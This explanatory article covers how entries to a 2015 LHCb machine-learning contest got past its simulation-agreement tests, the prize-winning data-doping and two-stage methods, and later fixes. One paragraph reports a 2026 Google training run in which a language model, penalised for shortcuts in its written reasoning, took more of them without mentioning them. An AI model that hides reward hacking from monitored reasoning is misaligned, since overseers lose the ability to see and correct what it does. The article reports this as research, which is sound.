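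Even then, the maximum would not close the loophole that the power transform used. Suppose a classifier gives top scores to a share ε of all the events and to a share q of those in one mass range, and otherwise ranks events without regard to mass. Chance aside, the CvM distance for that range works out as

CvM_range = (q − ε)² / 3

The difference between q and ε can reach 0.077 before the distance exceeds 0.002. A search uses strict thresholds that keep far less than 7.7% of the background, so a classifier could pass even if every background event it kept were at the tau's mass.

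The classifier that produced the false peak at the start of this section, for example, kept 5% of the background in the window and 1% elsewhere, or about 1.5% overall. Its CvM distance in the window is 0.0004, a fifth of the limit, and its average over all masses is 0.00005. It would easily pass either version of the test, even though it produces 40 events where physicists expected 8.

A test for false peaks would have to compare, across masses, the share of background events that survive a strict threshold. If the threshold keeps 1% of the background, a mass range with 200 events has only two left, and a fivefold excess would be 10. To detect smaller distortions, the organisers would have needed thousands of background events in each range.

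## Entries that served the tests' purpose, and later attempts

A committee chose the winners of the physics prize, so an entry could win without ranking high on the leaderboard. Both winning entries used the control events to adjust the classifier itself, but in very different ways.

### The physics prize

Chrząszcz announced the winners at the Montreal workshop on 11 December 2015. He and six colleagues had judged the entries by four criteria:

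- the simplicity, straightforwardness or originality of the approach
- its demands on processors and memory
- its suitability for use in production
- its robustness when training data are scarce

None of these mentions simulation artefacts or the reconstructed mass, though the committee's reasons for its choices concerned artefacts. The organisers also examined the top 20 participants' solutions and, according to Rousseau and Ustyuzhanin, found several that had not inflated their scores by unphysical means.

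The plan was for a single $2,000 prize, supported by Intel, but the committee thought the entries good enough to award two. One went to Gaitan, research director at the company Grupo AIA, who had earned his doctorate on ALEPH, an earlier CERN experiment. The other went to Rakhlin, who was self-employed and had previously worked for a bank. CERN Courier reported that their methods suited cases where training samples are small and do not perfectly match the real data.

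### Data doping

In the contest's training data, every simulated event is signal. Gaitan changed this by adding simulated events labelled as background. He called the method data doping, after the practice of adding a small impurity to a semiconductor to change how it conducts. It has four steps:

1. Leave out the reconstructed mass and any features that make it easy to compute.
2. Take a few thousand simulated control events, label them as background and add them to the training data.
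3. Train a classifier made of decision trees to separate signal from background.
4. Repeat with different numbers of doping events and trees, and keep the combination with the highest weighted AUC that still passes the agreement test.

The training file has 67,533 events, of which 62% are signal, according to Baalouch, Poli and colleagues (2019), in *Sim-to-Real Domain Adaptation For High Energy Physics*. With the 3,960 doping events that Gaitan settled on, the mixture is roughly as follows:

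| Events | Labelled signal | Labelled background |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 42,000 | 3,960 (none before doping) |
| Real | none | 26,000 |

Over 90% of the simulated events are still signal, so looking simulated remains a useful cue overall. Doping works where control events resemble signal events. Take a group of training events that are alike in all their legitimate features, with S signal events, B real background events and D doping events. Suppose that some artefact is *a* times as common in simulated events as in real ones. Among the events that have the artefact, the odds of signal are

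odds = S × a / (B + D × a)

Without doping, D is zero and the odds grow in proportion to *a*, but doping caps them at S/D. If S and B are both 100 and the artefact is 20 times as common in simulation, the odds are 20 to 1 without doping and 1.8 to 1 with 50 doping events in the group.

With only one doping event in the group, the odds are still 17 to 1. If the features let a classifier recognise control events, it can learn to give them low scores and keep using artefacts to score everything else, which is the loophole that Louppe and Head described. Gaitan made this harder by leaving out the mass, which best distinguishes the two decays, but they still differ in other ways, such as lifetime.

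The doped classifier had a weighted AUC of 0.9893, a KS distance of 0.087 and a CvM distance of 0.0011. It passed both tests without Gaitan altering its scores afterwards. Its weighted AUC was well below the leaders' near-perfect scores but above the 0.980 of Wójcik's classifier without the mass. The KS distance was just under the limit of 0.09, as expected, since Gaitan searched for the highest score that would still pass. More doping might have removed more of the dependence on artefacts.

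Gaitan titled this part of his talk "Breaking the rules", because the method uses control events for training. Training on them also makes the agreement test weaker evidence, since the classifier has already learned from the kind of event the test uses. The committee still gave him the prize. Gaitan called the technique "probably good for physics". Chrząszcz was more optimistic and said that it might help in every analysis where differences between simulation and data are a problem.

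### Rakhlin's two-stage network

Rakhlin first trained an ensemble of 20 neural networks to separate signal from background, using all the available features. He then fed their output and the original features into another network, which he adjusted until it passed the tests. Rousseau and Ustyuzhanin describe his method.

Rakhlin first trained the second network to reproduce the first stage's scores. He used gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's weights in the direction that reduces its error, and this took one to three passes through the data. He then used Powell's method to improve the AUC, the KS distance and the CvM distance together. Gradient descent does not work for this, because the three measures depend on the whole set of scores at once and have no usable derivatives. Powell's method searches along one direction at a time and needs only the value of the quantity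 being improved.

The resulting network passed the tests, and its performance on the signal channel dropped only in the third decimal place. Chrząszcz said the solution made the committee very optimistic because it dealt with three familiar problems in the study of rare decays: small samples, imperfect simulation, and transferring information from the control channel to the signal channel.

There is reason to doubt that it solved the second of these. Tuning a classifier directly on a test is legitimate if the only way to do better on the test is to rely less on artefacts. But the second network also had the original features, so it could recognise control events and change their scores while leaving the signal scores almost unchanged. If artefacts had contributed much to the first stage's performance, removing them should have lowered it by more than a change in the third decimal place. Either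 they contributed little, or the second network still used them.

Rakhlin could also limit how far the second network moved from its starting point. This prevents large changes, but it also preserves any reliance on artefacts from the first stage. In this respect, his method is closer to Louppe and Head's recipe than to data doping, though it adjusts the control scores gently instead of randomising them. Comparing its scores on simulated signal and simulated control events, as the organisers later suggested, would help to show whether it relied on artefacts.

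Something similar happened in 2026, when a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached a language model's written reasoning during a training run at Google (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), adds that this was a small run, separate from any production model, and that signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves became 26% more common. In both cases, pressure on a visible sign of a shortcut reduced the sign and left the shortcut in place. However, many of the contest's entrants evaded the tests on purpose, whereas in Google's run the training process produced the change by itself, as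 the random search did in Louppe and Head's toy example. Google could also look for shortcuts in the finished solutions, while LHCb has no real signal events to check.

### Reweighting the simulation

Louppe and Head recommended correcting the simulated events before the classifier learns from them. Ordinary training looks for the classifier φ that makes the average loss on the training events as small as possible:

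(1/N) × Σ L(φ(xᵢ))

Here xᵢ stands for the features of event i, and the loss L measures how wrong the classifier's score is. For signal, the average is over simulated events, so the classifier becomes good at recognising simulated signal. To make it good at recognising real signal, one can weight each simulated event by how much more or less common such events are in reality:

(1/N) × Σ [p_real(xᵢ) / p_sim(xᵢ)] × L(φ(xᵢ))

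The densities p_real and p_sim describe how often events with given features occur in reality and in the simulation. Nobody can measure p_real for a decay that no one has observed, so Louppe and Head proposed taking the ratio from the control channel:

p_real(x) / p_sim(x) ≈ p_real-control(x) / p_sim-control(x) = r(x)

One way to estimate r(x) is to train a separate classifier to tell real control events from simulated ones. If the two samples are the same size and this classifier gives an event probability c of being real, then r(x) is c / (1 − c).

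Suppose 30% of simulated control events have very clean tracks, but only 15% of real ones do. Simulated signal events with such tracks then get a weight of 0.5, and the others get a weight of 85/70, or about 1.21. If 30% of the simulated signal events have very clean tracks, those events count as 15% of the total after weighting. Clean tracks then help identify signal only as much as they would in real data.

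The control events are used only to compute the weights, so the classifier gains nothing by recognising them. This closes the loophole, provided that the simulation makes the same errors for both decays. Data doping relies on the same assumption, but reweighting needs a stricter form of it, because the ratio has to be right for each combination of features. The ratio may be wrong for the third muon, since the control channel has a pion in its place, and it is hard to estimate for combinations that are common in signal events but rare in control events. Weighting also cannot supply kinds of event that the simulation never produces. Louppe and Head presented the method as a proposal, without results on the contest's data.

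### An adversarial network

Baalouch and colleagues applied a domain-adversarial neural network to the contest's data in 2019. The network has one hidden layer of 100 units and two outputs. The main output separates signal from background, and the other classifies control events as simulated or real. Training adjusts the hidden layer to make the second classification harder. The aim is to remove information that distinguishes simulated events from real ones while keeping what is needed to separate signal from background.

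They compared it with a plain network of the same size:

| Network | Accuracy | KS distance |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 88.1% | 0.19 |
| Adversarial | 84.0% | 0.06 |

The plain network would have failed the agreement test, and the adversarial one would have passed easily. The adversarial network was four percentage points less accurate, but it may not be less accurate on real data, because the plain network may have gained those points from artefacts. No one can check this without real signal events.

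Baalouch and colleagues describe the KS distances as those for the process of interest. Real events of that kind do not exist, so the distances must come from the control channel. They conclude that any signal the network found in real data would be "directly validated as a discovery". This does not follow, because a hidden layer can blur the difference between simulated and real events in the control channel and preserve it elsewhere. They also did not report how the scores depended on the reconstructed mass, so a peak could have come from background alone.

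### Later contests

The Tracking Machine Learning (TrackML) challenge ran in 2018 and 2019. For each collision, entrants had to reconstruct about 10,000 tracks from about 100,000 points where particles crossed a simulated detector. In the first phase, on Kaggle, entrants uploaded their answers and were scored on accuracy. In the second, they were also scored on speed, so they had to upload their software, which the organisers ran on standard hardware.

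Rousseau and Ustyuzhanin report that the organisers had neither the time nor the expertise to block every sophisticated hack. They forbade hacking in the rules and expected that requiring entrants to submit their software would deter it. They also turned off logging, because a program could have written information about the test data into its log for use in a later entry. After the contest, they found no sign of hacking.

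This is only modest evidence for bans. TrackML had less to exploit, since its training and test data came from the same simulation and its score measured the task fairly directly. Some entrants uploaded compiled libraries, so the organisers could not read their code during the contest. The safeguards may also have put people off: 656 participants joined the accuracy phase, but only seven scored above zero in the speed phase. Rousseau and Ustyuzhanin attribute this to several causes, including the difficulty of the problem, the need to write in C++ and the hidden logs. A ban can also deter only people who know they are cheating, so it would not have stopped the accidental shortcut in Louppe and Head's toy example.

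The FAIR Universe contest of 2024, described in *FAIR Universe HiggsML Uncertainty Dataset and Competition* (Benato, Bhimji and colleagues, 2024), required entrants to account for errors in the simulation. The organisers gave entrants simulated collisions and a program that could distort them in six ways, for example by miscalibrating the measured energy of some particles or changing the amount of background. Entrants then received test sets with unknown distortions. For each set, they had to estimate the number of Higgs events relative to the Standard Model's prediction and give an interval that should contain the true value 68.27% of the time.

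The score was

score = −ln((w + 0.01) × f(c))

where w is the average width of the intervals and c is the share of them that contain the true value. The penalty f is 1 when c is close to 68.27% and rises steeply on either side, more steeply when the intervals are too narrow. With 100 test sets, an entrant whose intervals contain the truth only half the time gets a penalty of almost 15. To make up for that, the intervals would have to be about 15 times narrower.

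An entrant who ignored the distortions would lose points, because their intervals would miss the true value too often. In 2015, relying on simulation errors raised an entrant's score, and only a separate test guarded against it. The FAIR Universe organisers could build the safeguard into the score because they had made the distortions themselves and knew the true values.

The main limitation of the Fair Universe contest is that entrants knew the six forms the distortions could take, which is why Benato and colleagues call its errors "known unknowns". There was no such list for the artefacts in LHCb's simulation. The organisers also found a trick specific to the contest. The true value never exceeded 3, so entrants could cut off their intervals there, which would make no sense in a real measurement. This improved the score by narrowing the intervals when the true value was large. *Fair Universe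 Higgs Uncertainty Challenge* (Chakkappai, Bhimji and colleagues, 2025) reports that the two best entries used different methods and shared first place because they were too close to rank.

### LHCb's 2026 search

LHCb faced the problem again in *Search for τ−→μ−μ+μ− decays at the LHCb experiment with Run 2 data*, which used collisions from 2016 to 2018. It trained two classifiers on simulated signal and on real background from a narrow part of the sidebands, between 20 and 30 MeV/c² from the tau's mass. The first used geometry, transverse momenta and isolation to reject tracks that cross by chance. The second used particle identification and pseudorapidity to reject pions and kaons mistaken for muons. The collaboration split the task to improve performance, but this also made it harder for the classifiers to reconstruct the mass, because calculating it from the tracks' momenta requires both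 transverse momentum and pseudorapidity, and neither classifier had both for the three tracks.

The collaboration then corrected the simulation in stages, using the control channel:

1. It reweighted the simulated events with decision trees, to correct for errors in the kinematics and the detector response. This is the kind of correction that Louppe and Head had recommended for training.
2. It corrected the muon-identification features separately.
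3. It corrected for the small differences that remained between the classifiers' scores on simulated and real control events.

Comparing scores in this way has the same weakness as the agreement test, in that it can miss a classifier that treats control events as a special case. This matters less here because the physicists were not competing for a leaderboard position and had no reason to build such a classifier.

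The search also provided a check against false peaks. The collaboration hid the events near the tau's mass until the end of the analysis and predicted their number from the sidebands. It expected 1,444 ± 17 background events and found 1,451. If the classifiers had strongly favoured background near the tau's mass, the count would have been clearly higher. The resulting limit on the branching fraction was 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ at 90% confidence, close to the expected 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ and less than half the collaboration's 2015 limit.

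### Kégl's objection

Balázs Kégl of the French research organisation CNRS, who had helped run the 2014 Higgs contest, doubted that contests could solve such problems. In an abstract for the programme of the Montreal workshop, *Applying (machine) Learning to Experimental Physics*, he called contests long job interviews for participants and publicity for organisers. He said they were useful for benchmarking and teaching but would not deliver even a prototype of a solution, partly because a contest can only pose "a diluted or abstract version of the real problem". He also argued that they encourage neither collaboration nor creativity, and proposed collaborative hackathons instead.

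Rousseau and Ustyuzhanin concede that turning physicists' judgement into rules for Kaggle simplified it and gave entrants a reason to hack the result. LHCb trained the classifiers for its 2026 search without data doping or Rakhlin's second network.

TrackML is a partial counterexample. Its fastest winning program took half a second per collision on two processor cores, while Rousseau and Ustyuzhanin estimate that the experiments' own programs needed at least ten seconds on one core. But the contest's data left out some complications, such as points shared between tracks, so the program's performance in a real experiment was still unknown.

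The Higgs contest also gave physicists a tool they still use. Early in that contest, Tianqi Chen and Bing Xu released XGBoost, a fast program for training boosted trees, and helped other entrants use it. They finished 45th, but the jury gave them a special prize. Both classifiers in LHCb's 2026 search used XGBoost. Because it is a general tool, LHCb's physicists still had to choose the features, correct the simulation and estimate the background themselves.
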